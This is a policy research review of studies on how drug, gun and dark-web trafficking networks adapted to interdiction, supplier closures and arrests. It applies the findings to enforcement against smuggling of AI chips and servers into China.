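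The lead author concluded in the University of Alabama's *Research Shows Cocaine Trafficking Adapts to Law Enforcement Efforts* that supply-side strategies alone are "at best, ineffective and, at worst, intensifying the trafficking problem". The NarcoLogic model does not fully support this. Tougher interdiction displaces the trade in the model, but it also reduces deliveries. The researchers set the amount of cocaine entering the region from the database, so every extra kilo seized means one fewer reaching Mexico. Real traffickers might send more cocaine to make up for the losses, but the model leaves that out. It is therefore better evidence about where traffic goes than about how much gets through.

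Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, tested whether placing interdiction teams better would make them more effective. They kept 16 teams on land, added up to ten at sea, and used mathematical optimization to station them where they could cover the most traffic. More teams again seized more cocaine, but neither the value seized nor the number of routes in use changed significantly. Traffickers responded by sending smaller shipments over shorter distances to more places. Magliocca and colleagues caution that the model lets any location trade with any other, which probably makes traffickers more adaptable than they are in reality.

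### Repeated and combined strikes

*Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian Federal Police intelligence network, makes a theoretical case for repeated attacks in quick succession. If the police strike again before a network has settled from the last attack, its ability to repair itself hardly matters. The researchers didn't have the data to estimate how long settling takes. Against chip smugglers, each action would have to come before they replaced the brokers or hubs lost in the previous one. Criminal cases probably take too long to build, but BIS can act faster by holding shipments, as it did with Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer.

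Van Elteren and colleagues simulated arresting up to 20 people at once, using Dutch police data on 295 people and 603 links between them. In their model, people gain from crime when their contacts, and their contacts' contacts, can fill all the roles a criminal organisation needs, but they lose by being visible. They can change their contacts and whether they take part in crime. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness (those who most often connect others) reduced crime more than most other approaches, but the reduction faded in the version fitted to the Dutch data. Some interventions left more people involved in crime with fewer links between them, making the network harder for police to see. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports that the researchers advise replacing single large operations with continuing action that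 adapts as a network changes.

The fading effect owes a good deal to one setting. The chance that someone makes a change that would improve their payoff by Δ is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/ε))

where ε measures how erratic people's decisions are. The fitted value is 11, so people would accept a one-point gain only 52 per cent of the time and a ten-point gain 71 per cent of the time. When decisions are this erratic, the model settles into the same state wherever it starts, so a network will tend to recover from almost any strike. When decisions are more consistent and crime is cheap, the model can settle into several different states, and a large enough strike might move it permanently into one with less crime.

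The researchers also judged interventions by the largest change that followed, in either direction, so a brief surge in crime could count as much as a lasting one. They removed people with unknown roles, which cut the dataset from 8,995 entries to 603. Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete and unreliable. In the server example, an agency that didn't know about a second front company would expect a strike on the first to stop all 100 servers a month, when it would stop only 50.

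Two other simulations suggest that the best target depends on how much of the market an agency can attack. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) used records of 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of an online black market. Removing the most important users worked when the attack covered a large part of the market, but when it covered only a small part, removing many minor users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more deals. The many dealers who sell chips openly in China resemble such a market, but they are largely beyond the reach of US agencies.

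Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, modelled mass arrests over five years, using evidence from a police investigation into a Camorra drug group in Naples. Some simulated groups favoured efficiency, with close coordination and large volumes, while others favoured security by limiting their size and what members knew. Efficient groups did better when arrests were light, but secure groups were more likely to survive heavy arrests. Sustained pressure could therefore reduce a trade even if many groups survive, because the survivors handle smaller volumes. However, the study measured the survival, membership and revenue of groups rather than the total supply of drugs, so we cannot tell from it whether rivals would take over the customers of a group that collapsed.

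In the chip trade, cloud companies that buy in bulk are the efficient type and shell companies are the secure type. If Manzi and Calderoni's result also applies to chip smuggling, heavy enforcement would push smugglers towards shell companies.

### Replacement rules for server resellers

Nobody seems to have published a simulation of the chip trade. Existing models of trafficking networks can still help if their rules for replacing people who are removed match how chip resellers work. Some models meet this condition, but only at one end of the supply chain.

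| Replacement rule | Where it fits the chip trade | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contact of the missing broker takes over (Duijn and colleagues) | Dealers and brokers inside China | Companies that buy from server makers |
| The replacement must have a particular skill (Bright and colleagues) | Front companies that can pass checks, and insiders who can help them | Dealers, who need no special access |
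| Any location can trade with any other (the 2022 version of NarcoLogic, by Magliocca and colleagues) | Freight routes after a server has left its first buyer | Purchases from server makers, and countries that need a US licence |
| People choose partners by weighing profit against exposure (van Elteren and colleagues) | Smugglers and their Chinese customers | Suppliers that don't know where the servers will go |

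Drug producers want to find new distributors when they lose one. Server makers also want new customers, but they have to check them, so action against a front company could stop its orders until another front company passes the checks. Bright and colleagues' rule is the closest match for this end of the chain. But Megaspeed's quick certification as an Nvidia cloud provider suggests that the necessary access may not be very hard to get.

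A realistic model would therefore need to include both how long checks take and how often smugglers pass them. Suppose the front company in the example is closed, each attempt to replace it takes three months, and half of the attempts succeed. Restoring supply would take six months on average, and buyers would lose 600 servers. If stricter checks let only one attempt in five succeed, the wait would rise to 15 months and the loss to 1,500 servers. But smugglers could respond by submitting five applications at once. If the outcomes were independent, the average wait would fall to about four and a half months, less than before the checks became stricter. Stricter checks would then work only if suppliers could recognise that the applications came from the same people.

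## Before-and-after studies of pressure on smuggling routes

In the simulations, smugglers adapted because researchers gave them rules for doing so. Other studies examine how real smugglers responded when governments put pressure on a route. Critics of the drug war often expect a strict balloon effect, in which the trade grows elsewhere by as much as it shrinks on the targeted route, leaving the total unchanged. There is better evidence that the trade grows elsewhere than that the total stays the same, because finding drugs or guns on a new route is much easier than measuring a whole illegal market.

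### Drug flights from Peru to Colombia

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought cocaine paste there, a half-processed product of the leaf, and flew it home in small aircraft to turn it into cocaine. From the late 1980s to 2001 the United States sponsored the Air Bridge Denial Program to stop these flights. US radar stations and surveillance planes spotted suspicious aircraft, and South American air forces forced them to land or shot them down. According to *Squeezing the balloon* (Friesendorf 2005), planners expected that farmers who lost their Colombian buyers would face falling prices and give up coca. They also expected laboratories in Colombia to run short of paste and cocaine to become more expensive in the United States.

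The pressure was patchy until 1995. In May 1994 the United States stopped sharing intelligence on flights because officials feared that American staff would be liable for accidental deaths. Sharing resumed after the government exempted its staff from liability, and Peru began to shoot down planes in earnest. Between January and September 1995 the price of coca paste in Peru's main growing area fell from $850 to $100 a kilo. Pilots charged about $30,000 to fly a load across the border in 1994 and about $180,000 by 1997.

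The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, attributed the pilots' strong reaction to cumulative risk. A pilot who faces a 12 per cent chance of interception on each flight has a 46 per cent chance (0.88⁶) of completing six flights. Friesendorf notes that scholars have heavily criticised the institute's work on drugs, but there is other evidence that pilots paid attention to the risk. When Peru suspended shoot-downs for over a month in late 1995, smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply.

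Coca growing then moved to Colombia. The figures below, in hectares, are US State Department estimates.

| Year | Peru | Colombia | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 115,300 | 50,900 | 166,200 |
| 1997 | 68,800 | 79,500 | 148,300 |
| 1998 | 51,000 | 101,800 | 152,800 |
| 1999 | 38,700 | 122,500 | 161,200 |
| 2000 | 34,100 | 136,200 | 170,300 |

By 1997 Colombia had gained about 62 per cent of the coca area that Peru had lost since 1995, and the two countries together grew 11 per cent less coca. By 2000 Colombia had gained more than Peru had lost. If the whole Colombian increase was displacement from Peru, displacement was partial for about four years and then complete. This probably overstates displacement from Peru, because Bolivia also halved its coca area between 1998 and 2001, and some of the new Colombian fields must have replaced Bolivian ones. Coca area is also a rough guide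 to cocaine output, because farmers hide coca among legal crops and yields rose in the late 1990s.

Traffickers also used more routes. Some pilots flew over Brazil or along Ecuador's coast, while other traffickers carried paste by river or road to airstrips near the Brazilian border. Peruvians and Bolivians also began to make more cocaine themselves and export it without the Colombians. In Bolivia, finished cocaine rose from 9 per cent of seized coca products in 1994 to 61 per cent in 1995.

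Several other changes pushed coca towards Colombia at the same time. From 1991 a fungus destroyed an estimated 30 per cent of the crop in Peru's main growing valley. Peru defeated most of the Shining Path, a guerrilla movement that had protected growers, and could then destroy more fields. In Colombia, police arrested the leaders of the Cali cartel in 1995. The smaller groups that took over had no aircraft for fetching coca paste from abroad, so they got Colombian farmers to plant coca, often in areas that rebels or paramilitaries controlled. Colombian cultivation had also been rising since at least 1992, before the main campaign began.

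Friesendorf uses the fall in Peruvian prices to separate some of these causes. The fungus and the destruction of fields reduced the supply of coca, which should have raised its price. The price fell, so the more likely cause is a loss of buyers. Both the shoot-downs and the Cali arrests could have produced that loss. Friesendorf concludes that some displacement would have happened without the programme, but more slowly and on a smaller scale. This seems a fair reading, although the evidence on flights is very poor. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in 1994 gave figures from 0 to 31 for the number of planes shot down over Peru.

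In the chip trade, the closest equivalent to planting coca at home is buying Chinese-made chips. That switch should be slower, because it needs factories that took China years to build, but it would be just as hard to reverse.

### Diversion along Mexican roads

Governments tend to crack down where they expect trouble, so simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used close elections to avoid this problem. Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, began a large campaign against traffickers in December 2006. Mayors from his party, the PAN, were more likely than others to ask for federal help, and they appointed the local police chiefs, whose information the federal forces needed.

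Dell compared 70 municipalities where the PAN candidate for mayor won by five percentage points or less with 82 where the PAN candidate lost by five points or less. The two groups had similar earlier levels of violence and were similar in 25 characteristics, including income, distance to the United States and past politics, so chance had largely decided which places got a PAN mayor. After the new mayors took office, the annual rate of drug-related killings was about 33 per 100,000 people higher where the PAN had won. Most of the dead were traffickers, and Dell thinks that rivals were attacking gangs that the crackdowns had weakened.

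To find out whether drugs also moved elsewhere, Dell built a model in which drugs travel from each producing municipality along the shortest road to a border crossing or port. Whenever a narrowly elected PAN mayor took office, Dell closed that municipality to traffic in the model and recalculated the routes. Dell then checked the predicted routes against confidential records of drug seizures in 1,869 other municipalities.

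When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance of a seizure there in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent, and the value of drugs seized rose by about 18 per cent. In the NarcoLogic model of cocaine traffic, smugglers also moved to new routes, but Dell's result is stronger evidence because the map of predicted routes was drawn without the seizure records.

Harder searching by police is an unlikely explanation for the rise in seizures on the new routes. Dell tested this with cocaine, which enters Mexico from abroad and mostly travels on different roads from the drugs produced there. Cocaine seizures did not rise significantly where the model predicted new traffic in Mexican drugs. The result also held when Dell excluded municipalities next to a crackdown, where federal forces may have been active too. When Dell placed imaginary crackdowns at random 1,000 times, only six trials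 produced a significant effect. But when Dell added elections from 2009 and 2010, the rise in the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

An 18 per cent rise in seizures does not mean that 18 per cent of the traffic moved, because the share also depends on how many roads gained traffic. For example, a crackdown might close a road that carried 100 loads a month, where each of the surrounding roads also carried 100. If seizures rise in line with traffic, an 18 per cent rise on five of those roads means that 90 loads moved, while the same rise on only two roads means that 36 moved. Dell declined to estimate the share because there are no good figures for how much farmers grew or what fraction the police caught on each road. Dell still considers a large, lasting fall in supply unlikely, partly because Mexican heroin gained ground in the US market during the crackdown. It might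 have gained even more without the crackdown, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence of diversion.

Dell also used the model to estimate where enforcement would raise traffickers' costs most. Tripling the cost of using the 25 best-chosen stretches of road would raise traffickers' total costs by 17 per cent. These are not the 25 busiest stretches, because closing a busy road achieves little if there is a good detour. For about 15 per cent of stretches, making the road costlier would lower traffickers' total costs, because each trafficker picks the cheapest route without considering the crowding this causes for others. Closing one road can therefore spread traffic out better.

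Most of the crowding in the model happens at border crossings and ports, which are hard to bypass. The equivalents in the chip trade are the sales desks of Nvidia and the server makers, while trading hubs are more like the roads.

### Falling shares and falling totals

A US government study from around 2002 tried to measure displacement between cocaine routes more directly. The analysts interviewed imprisoned traffickers, who described how they judged risks and changed their plans. Because prisoners may not tell the truth, the analysts then looked for the same behaviour in records of cocaine shipments between 1991 and 1999. They counted known shipments each month on ten routes, by air and by sea. For each enforcement operation, they compared the change in shipments on the targeted routes with the change on all the others.

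Analysts tested 13 operations and found that seven were followed by a significant shift away from the targeted routes. The number fell to four when they counted only shipments that intelligence had confirmed. They did this because extra patrols detect more shipments wherever they go, which can change the records even if smuggling stays the same.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison can mistake a drop in smuggling for displacement. Suppose a targeted route carries 20 shipments a month and the others carry 80. If an operation stops 10 of the 20 and nothing else changes, the targeted route has declined relative to the others. The analysts' test could count this as displacement, even though no shipments have moved to other routes and the total has fallen by a tenth. A positive result therefore shows that an operation affected the targeted route, but not what happened to the missing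 shipments.

The best-known study of a limit on gun sales has the same weakness. In the early 1990s traffickers bought handguns in Virginia, where dealers could sell any number to one customer, and resold them in north-eastern cities. From July 1993 Virginia limited each customer to one handgun a month. *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (Weil and Knox, 1996) examined 14,606 guns that police had recovered in criminal investigations and federal officials had traced to the original sale. It compared guns bought in the four years before the law with those bought in the 21 months after it.

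The Virginian-Pilot, a local newspaper, reported the main result. Of some 3,200 guns bought before the law and traced in New York, New Jersey and three New England states, 35 per cent had come from Virginia. Of the more than 900 bought after the law, 16 per cent had. The drop in the total from 3,200 to 900 is weak evidence of an effect, because the second period was shorter and its guns had less time to turn up at crime scenes. But the drop in Virginia's share is large enough to suggest that the law changed where traffickers bought guns.

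It is much harder to tell whether fewer guns went north. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of Virginia's One-Gun-a-Month Law* (1995), Weil and Knox used only guns traced to the south-eastern states, so the percentages probably show Virginia's share of south-eastern guns. Before the law, 35 of every 100 such guns came from Virginia and 65 from its neighbours.

| What traffickers did after the law | Guns from Virginia | Guns from other south-eastern states | Total | Virginia's share |
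|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 35 | 65 | 100 | 35% |
| Replaced every lost gun in a neighbouring state | 16 | 84 | 100 | 16% |
| Replaced none of them | 12 | 65 | 77 | 16% |

The same fall in Virginia's share is consistent with a net reduction of between zero and 23 per cent, if nothing else changed in the neighbouring states. The range would be wider if traffickers had also bought guns outside the region, or if the law had discouraged some from buying in neighbouring states.

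Weil and Knox worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, which supported such limits. Blackman, a critic of research based on gun traces, objected that police trace only a small and unrepresentative sample of the guns used in violent crime. If police chose guns to trace in the same way before and after the law, this problem matters less for a comparison over time than for an estimate of the size of the trade.

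Data on smuggled chips could easily mislead in the same way. Suppose investigators found that after Malaysia introduced export permits, its share of the smuggled chips they could trace had halved. That would be good evidence that the permits had hindered smugglers in Malaysia, but the number of chips reaching China might not have changed.

### When interdiction made cocaine scarcer

Prices at the end of the chain are a better guide to the total. If traffickers replace everything they lose at little extra cost, prices should barely change, but a real shortage should raise them. The US government analysts therefore also tested whether 17 operations and arrests had affected four series of US cocaine prices. Of the 68 combinations, 15 showed a significant effect, all of them price rises. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual threshold. The analysts also chose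 whichever time lag fitted best, which makes chance findings more common, but chance is unlikely to explain 15 rises and no falls.

The strongest effects came from action early in the supply chain. The analysts estimated that the shoot-down policy in Peru raised the US wholesale price of cocaine by $3.53 per pure gram after about six months, and that the arrests of the Orejuela brothers, who led the Cali cartel, added $4.71 almost at once. Together, the two events kept wholesale prices up for 12 consecutive months. Closer to the United States, several operations seemed to shift shipments, but only the long-running Border Shield and Gulf Shield, which the analysts had to treat as one operation, raised national prices. Traffickers could apparently avoid the others at little cost.

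Extra pay for pilots can explain only a small part of the price rise after the shoot-downs. A flight in the late 1980s carried between 800 and 2,500 pounds of paste, so another $150,000 for the pilot would add roughly $130 to $410 per kilo, while the US wholesale price rose by about $3,500 per kilo. The difference suggests a temporary shortage, similar to the one that has probably driven up the price of B300 servers in China. The cocaine shortage and the dip in coca growing both ended within a few years.

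Colombia later provided the best case of a large net reduction. Between 2000 and 2006 the government sprayed coca fields from the air, and the area under coca fell by about half. But estimated potential cocaine production fell by only 11 per cent, because each hectare yielded more. In 2006 the government changed strategy and began to seize much more cocaine. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo studied the period after this change in *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2019). In a brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, they put Colombia's cocaine supply at 522 tonnes in 2006 and 200 tonnes in 2009, a fall of 62 per cent. Retail and wholesale prices in the United States rose over the same period.

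*Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020) also looks for the shortage in Mexico, which grows no coca and whose cartels buy most of their cocaine from Colombia. Demand for cocaine is inelastic, so a shortage gives the cartels more money to fight over, and violence should rise. Violence in Mexico did rise in the months when Colombian seizures were high, and it rose most near the US border and where several cartels competed. The article attributes 10 to 14 per cent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009 to the fall in Colombian supply.

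This evidence of scarcity is indirect, but the monthly timing makes it more convincing than a comparison of yearly totals, because slow changes such as the growth of new cartels should not rise and fall with seizures in another country. However, the drop in supply to US consumers was probably much smaller than 62 per cent. At an elasticity of −0.5, a fall that large would have raised the retail price nearly sevenfold, and US prices rose by far less. Cocaine from Peru and Bolivia, or existing stocks, may have filled part of the gap, or the supply estimates may exaggerate the fall.

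The reduction also did not last. In *The record-breaking cocaine boom*, a report by the Alabama public radio station WBHM, the economists Du, Hansen, Zhang and Zou suggest that tough action in Colombia caused at least part of cocaine's earlier decline, but supply has since surged.

Seizures probably worked better than spraying because they came later in the process. A farmer can cheaply replant a sprayed field or grow more on the next one, but a trafficker who loses finished cocaine also loses the leaf, the processing and the time that went into it. Seizures should hurt chip smugglers in the same way, but customs officers catch few chips, and the Colombian results depended on seizing a large share of national output.

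### The reply to the balloon effect

Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, argue that critics of drug enforcement treat complete displacement as inevitable, although research on other crimes suggests otherwise. They cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention schemes. The reviewers found no displacement in 68 evaluations, and any displacement they did find was incomplete. In 39, they found that benefits spread beyond the scheme, which criminologists call diffusion. For example, drug traffickers might stop using a second road after police set up a checkpoint on the first, because they no longer know which roads are safe.

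These figures don't transfer easily to smuggling. Stopping a smuggler leaves customers who will pay someone else to take over, which isn't true of stopping a burglar. Windle and Farrell accept that prices can spread illegal production in this way, and give the example of Turkey, where successfully stopping opium growing in the 1970s may have encouraged cultivation elsewhere. Coca in Peru and Colombia was close to a case of complete displacement, although it took about five years and had several causes.

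The drug flights also showed little of what Windle and Farrell call residual benefit, meaning that offenders stay away for a while after enforcement stops because they don't know whether the police will return. Flights reportedly rose as soon as Peru suspended its shoot-downs. Pilots could probably learn within weeks that the air force had stopped firing. A front company buying servers has more trouble finding out whether BIS is still watching a supplier, so uncertainty might last longer in the chip trade.

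Windle and Farrell's second argument is that displacement can be a gain for enforcement. Smugglers presumably started with the route that suited them best, so a forced move loses them money, time and contacts, and some will give up. Pilots' fees in Peru and the detours in Dell's model both support this. But a first choice isn't always the cheapest in the long run. According to Friesendorf, growing coca at home reduced Colombian traffickers' transport costs and their risk of losing shipments. Once they had invested, they had less reason to go back.

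Displacement can also help if it moves the trade somewhere less harmful. Windle and Farrell open with a story about a European interior minister who, on hearing that preventing a crime in one place might only move it, told officials to try to push it as far as the border. Displacement can also do more harm, as when Colombia's new coca fields helped to fund rebels and paramilitaries in a civil war. For chips, the location of the route hardly matters to the US government, because the harm it wants to prevent occurs in China. Moving a shipment from Malaysia to India is therefore useful only if the chips arrive later, cost more or arrive in smaller numbers.

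Windle and Farrell's containment hypothesis is that the drug trade, which grew for decades because of better farming, cheaper transport and more open borders, would have grown much more without enforcement. Growth in the trade therefore doesn't prove that enforcement has failed. But they concede that nobody can know how large the trade would have been without enforcement, so their hypothesis fits any outcome, including one in which enforcement achieved nothing.

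Short-run data can partly solve this problem. Castillo and colleagues compared months with high and low cocaine seizures in the same market, so they did not need to know how much Colombia would have exported without any police. A similar test for chips would compare weekly prices in Shenzhen just before and after an enforcement action, provided the dates were known and enough servers were being sold to make the prices meaningful.

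## Before-and-after studies of action against suppliers, dealers and marketplaces

The effects of a raid on a company are easier to isolate than those of a long campaign along a smuggling route, because a raid happens on a specific date. Researchers have used such dates to study action against suppliers of drug ingredients, gun dealers, online drug markets and cartel leaders. In some cases the trade recovered within days, and in others it was still smaller years later.

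### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

Traffickers can make methamphetamine, a stimulant, from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are ingredients of asthma and cold medicines. In the early 1990s many of them bought the chemicals as tablets from mail-order firms. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996) describes one source of the tablets, Clifton Pharmaceuticals in Pennsylvania. Importers' declarations showed that Clifton was the main customer for huge quantities of both chemicals. It sold the tablets mostly to three mail-order firms, whose products kept turning up in illegal laboratories in California. Undercover agents bought 20 million tablets for $180,000, and in May 1995 the authorities seized 25 tonnes of the two chemicals at the plant.

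Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened in California after the government shut down Clifton and another supplier.

| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Time until it was near its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | −50% | 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | 18 months |
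| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell by 55 per cent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price was back to normal after four months, but the drug was still weaker than before, so the price alone would have understated how long the shortage lasted. If consumption fell by half and recovered steadily over 18 months, users missed about four and a half months' supply.

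Traffickers could afford to look for new suppliers because the ingredients cost them so little. The undercover purchase works out at about $150 per kilo of pseudoephedrine, or $200 to $300 per kilo of methamphetamine at the yields the DEA considered typical. The DEA estimated traffickers' profits at roughly $23,500 per kilo, so a tenfold rise in ingredient prices would have taken only about a tenth of the profit. The tripling of the drug's price must therefore reflect a real shortage. The current gap between US and Shenzhen prices for a B300 server gives new suppliers a similar incentive to enter the trade.

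Traffickers had also lost much of their foreign supply, which probably contributed to the shortage. Between June 1993 and December 1994, Swiss brokers supplied Mexican traffickers with at least 70 tonnes of ephedrine, and the DEA believed that another 100 tonnes came from other countries. US diplomacy had nearly ended this trade by January 1996, according to the agency. The trade declined at around the time the government closed the traffickers' domestic suppliers, which may explain why the closures had such a large effect.

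New federal rules on the sale of ephedrine also took effect in August 1995. James Cunningham's team attributes a 48 per cent fall in Californian hospital admissions and a 68-percentage-point fall in purity to these rules. These figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that the two teams are almost certainly attributing the same fall to different causes. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, criticises Cunningham's team for making premature assumptions about when controls took effect and for ignoring other explanations.

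Over their longer history, these controls have largely pushed producers to other products. When the United States restricted an earlier ingredient in 1980, laboratories learned to make it from other chemicals and later switched to ephedrine. Congress then regulated ephedrine powder but exempted tablets, and within a month of the law's passage the DEA found tablets at an illegal laboratory. After the government closed that loophole, traffickers switched to pseudoephedrine. Chip smugglers have fewer equally good substitutes.

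### Closing a supplier or regulating the shops

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 of the controls effective: both supplier closures, five of the ten rules for wholesalers and seven of the 25 for retailers. Two closures are too few to generalize from, and researchers may be more likely to study a closure that visibly disrupted the market.

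The other closure took place in Mexico in March 2007, when the authorities took action against Zhenli Ye Gon, head of Unimed Pharm Chem de México, on suspicion of illegally importing pseudoephedrine, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. The number of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45 per cent and had only partly recovered when the data ended in 2014.

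This closure may have had a longer effect than the one in 1995 because Mexico was also cutting off other sources of pseudoephedrine. It had been reducing legal imports since November 2005 and banned nearly all use of the chemical in July 2008. In 1995, other American distributors could still sell pseudoephedrine tablets. However, the overlap with the import limits makes it difficult to tell how much of the fall the closure caused.

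Restrictions on pharmacies did much less. Between 2004 and 2006 many US states limited sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, and police found 36 per cent fewer illegal laboratories in 35 states. The study that measured this fall found no change in price, consumption or arrests, because large producers had never relied on pharmacies. A later study cited by Giommoni and colleagues found that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but prices rose by only 30 to 55 per cent because traffickers brought in more from Mexico. In the areas farthest from the border, the imported share rose from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent.

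The state laws would have looked successful if judged by laboratory seizures, and counts of closed front companies could mislead chip investigators in the same way. According to the review, traffickers in the Czech Republic also responded to tighter rules by fetching ingredients from neighbouring countries that had not tightened theirs.

### The Australian heroin shortage

Heroin use in Australia grew rapidly in the 1990s, and in 1999 opioid overdoses killed 1,116 people aged 15 to 54. In January 2001 heroin suddenly became scarce in every state. Its price rose and its purity fell, most sharply in New South Wales, the largest market. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports 386 opioid deaths in that age group in 2001 and about the same number in each of the next three years.

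*The Causes, Course and Consequences of the Heroin Shortage in Australia* (Nicholas 2004) describes an 18-month investigation of the shortage. Researchers interviewed 82 dependent heroin users and 172 health and law enforcement staff in three states, and compared their accounts with records of seizures, arrests, overdoses and needle distribution.

Two other researchers, Dietze and Fitzgerald, accepted that supply had fallen sharply but questioned the word "shortage". They argued that there had been a glut in the late 1990s, so the market might only have returned to normal. Degenhardt and colleagues tested this with 17 sets of figures from New South Wales, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The main pattern separated the months before January 2001 from the months after and accounted for 47 per cent of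 the variation. Another pattern, which separated the peak of the glut from the rest of the period, accounted for 8 per cent.

This supports the view that the shortage was more than the end of a boom. Degenhardt and colleagues also conclude that the glut and the shortage were independent events, because the two patterns were uncorrelated. That doesn't follow, because the method produces uncorrelated patterns from any data.

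The dispute over the cause matters more. In 1999 and 2000 Australian police and customs, working with foreign agencies, arrested key people in the few centralised networks that supplied most of the country's heroin. They also seized more than a tonne in 2000, about 30 per cent of a year's consumption. Earlier studies found that routine seizures had little effect on price, but they looked at markets where police seized about 10 per cent.

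Another possible explanation for the shortage is that producers in the source countries made less heroin or switched to methamphetamine. Degenhardt and colleagues accept that this probably played a part, but point out that Australia ran short abruptly, and at least a year before other countries with the same sources. Something specific to Australia must therefore have happened, and the arrests and seizures are the best-documented possibility. Still, the researchers call enforcement only a probable contributing cause.

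They think the traffickers responded partly by sending their heroin to other countries. Globally, that is displacement, but for Australia it was a net reduction. US officials would similarly welcome it if smugglers began selling their servers to lawful buyers outside China.

After the networks collapsed, importers went back to the older method of sending many couriers with small quantities. *Using intervention time series analyses* reports that regular users could eventually find heroin again, but at a higher price and lower purity than in the 1990s. The small importers apparently could not import heroin as cheaply or in as much volume as the large ones. A shift in chip smuggling from cloud companies to shell companies would be a similar change.

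Many users bought other drugs instead, mainly cocaine in New South Wales and amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria. Degenhardt and colleagues take the fall in heroin consumption and spending as some evidence that demand was elastic, though economists usually assume that demand for drugs is inelastic. Easy access to treatment may have helped. Degenhardt and colleagues doubt that many countries could repeat the result, because Australia is an isolated island and a few networks had supplied its small market.

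### Gun dealers

Studies of gun dealers come closer to measuring the total flow than the study of Virginia's one-gun-a-month law, which showed only how the sources of traced guns changed. The dealer studies count new crime guns, which are guns that police recover in a crime within a year of their sale by a shop. A gun that reaches a criminal that quickly probably came through a trafficker or a buyer standing in for someone else.

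In 1999 a gun shop in the Milwaukee area changed its policy on selling small, cheap handguns. The number of new handguns of this type that police recovered in crimes in the city then fell by 96 per cent. The number of new crime guns of all types fell by 73 per cent for guns from this shop and by 44 per cent for the city as a whole.

These figures allow a rough test of whether other dealers filled the gap. If nothing changed at the other shops, a 73 per cent fall at one would cut the city's total by 44 per cent only if that shop had supplied about 60 per cent of the guns. If it had supplied 80 per cent, the fall at the shop alone would have cut the city's total by 58 per cent, so other dealers would have replaced about a quarter of the missing guns. In either case, most of the shop's reduction carried through to the city's total. But the count leaves out older guns, so it would miss a switch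 by criminals to older stolen or second-hand ones.

The improvement at the shop depended on the dealer's goodwill, and it did not last. A later study found that the number of its guns reaching criminals had risen sharply, and in 2006 the owner gave up the licence after action by federal regulators, according to ScienceBlog.

Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, studied a tougher approach, in which undercover police carried out stings on dealers suspected of illegal sales in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, and the authorities then announced lawsuits against them. The flow of new guns to criminals fell at once by 46 per cent in Chicago (margin of error 31 to 59 per cent). It fell gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities showed no change at the same time as Chicago and Detroit, so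 a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

If other dealers had taken over all the illegal business in Chicago, the total would have stayed the same. The announcement may have frightened dealers who were not targets of the stings, since they too had licences and legal customers to lose. Results differed across the three cities, so publicity of this kind doesn't always work.

A small share of dealers sells most crime guns, partly because those dealers sell more guns of every kind. A 1998 federal study found that 1.2 per cent of licensed dealers accounted for over 57 per cent of traced guns. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* reports that 10 per cent of dealers in the state had sold 95 per cent of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after the researchers adjusted for how many guns each dealer sold. Closing a large shop would achieve little if its customers could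 buy guns as easily from another dealer.

Similarly, two large buyers dominate Epoch AI's tally of chip-smuggling allegations, but their size doesn't show how hard they would be to replace.

Doctors are another example of licensed suppliers. In the SUFE Academic Newsletter interview *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market*, the economist Adam Soliman says that US action against a single doctor who overprescribed opioids reduced the county's supply of prescription opioids by about 10 per cent, and that the fall persisted and grew over time. Where legal supply fell, the black-market price of opioids rose relatively sharply. A fall in quantity together with a rise in price is better evidence of a real shortage than either alone.

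### Online drug markets

Online drug markets work like ordinary shopping sites, except that buyers and sellers hide their identities with special software and pay in cryptocurrency. In November 2014 police in the United States and Europe closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. In July 2017 the US authorities closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, in Operation Bayonet. Dutch police had secretly taken over a rival, Hansa, and ran it for about a month before shutting it down.

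*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) tracked the cryptocurrency that passed through dark web markets. Total trade fell after each closure but recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three days. Even a complete nine-day halt would have cut a year's sales by about 2.5 per cent. Weekly volume grew between 2014 and the end of 2019 despite Operation Onymous and the closures that followed.

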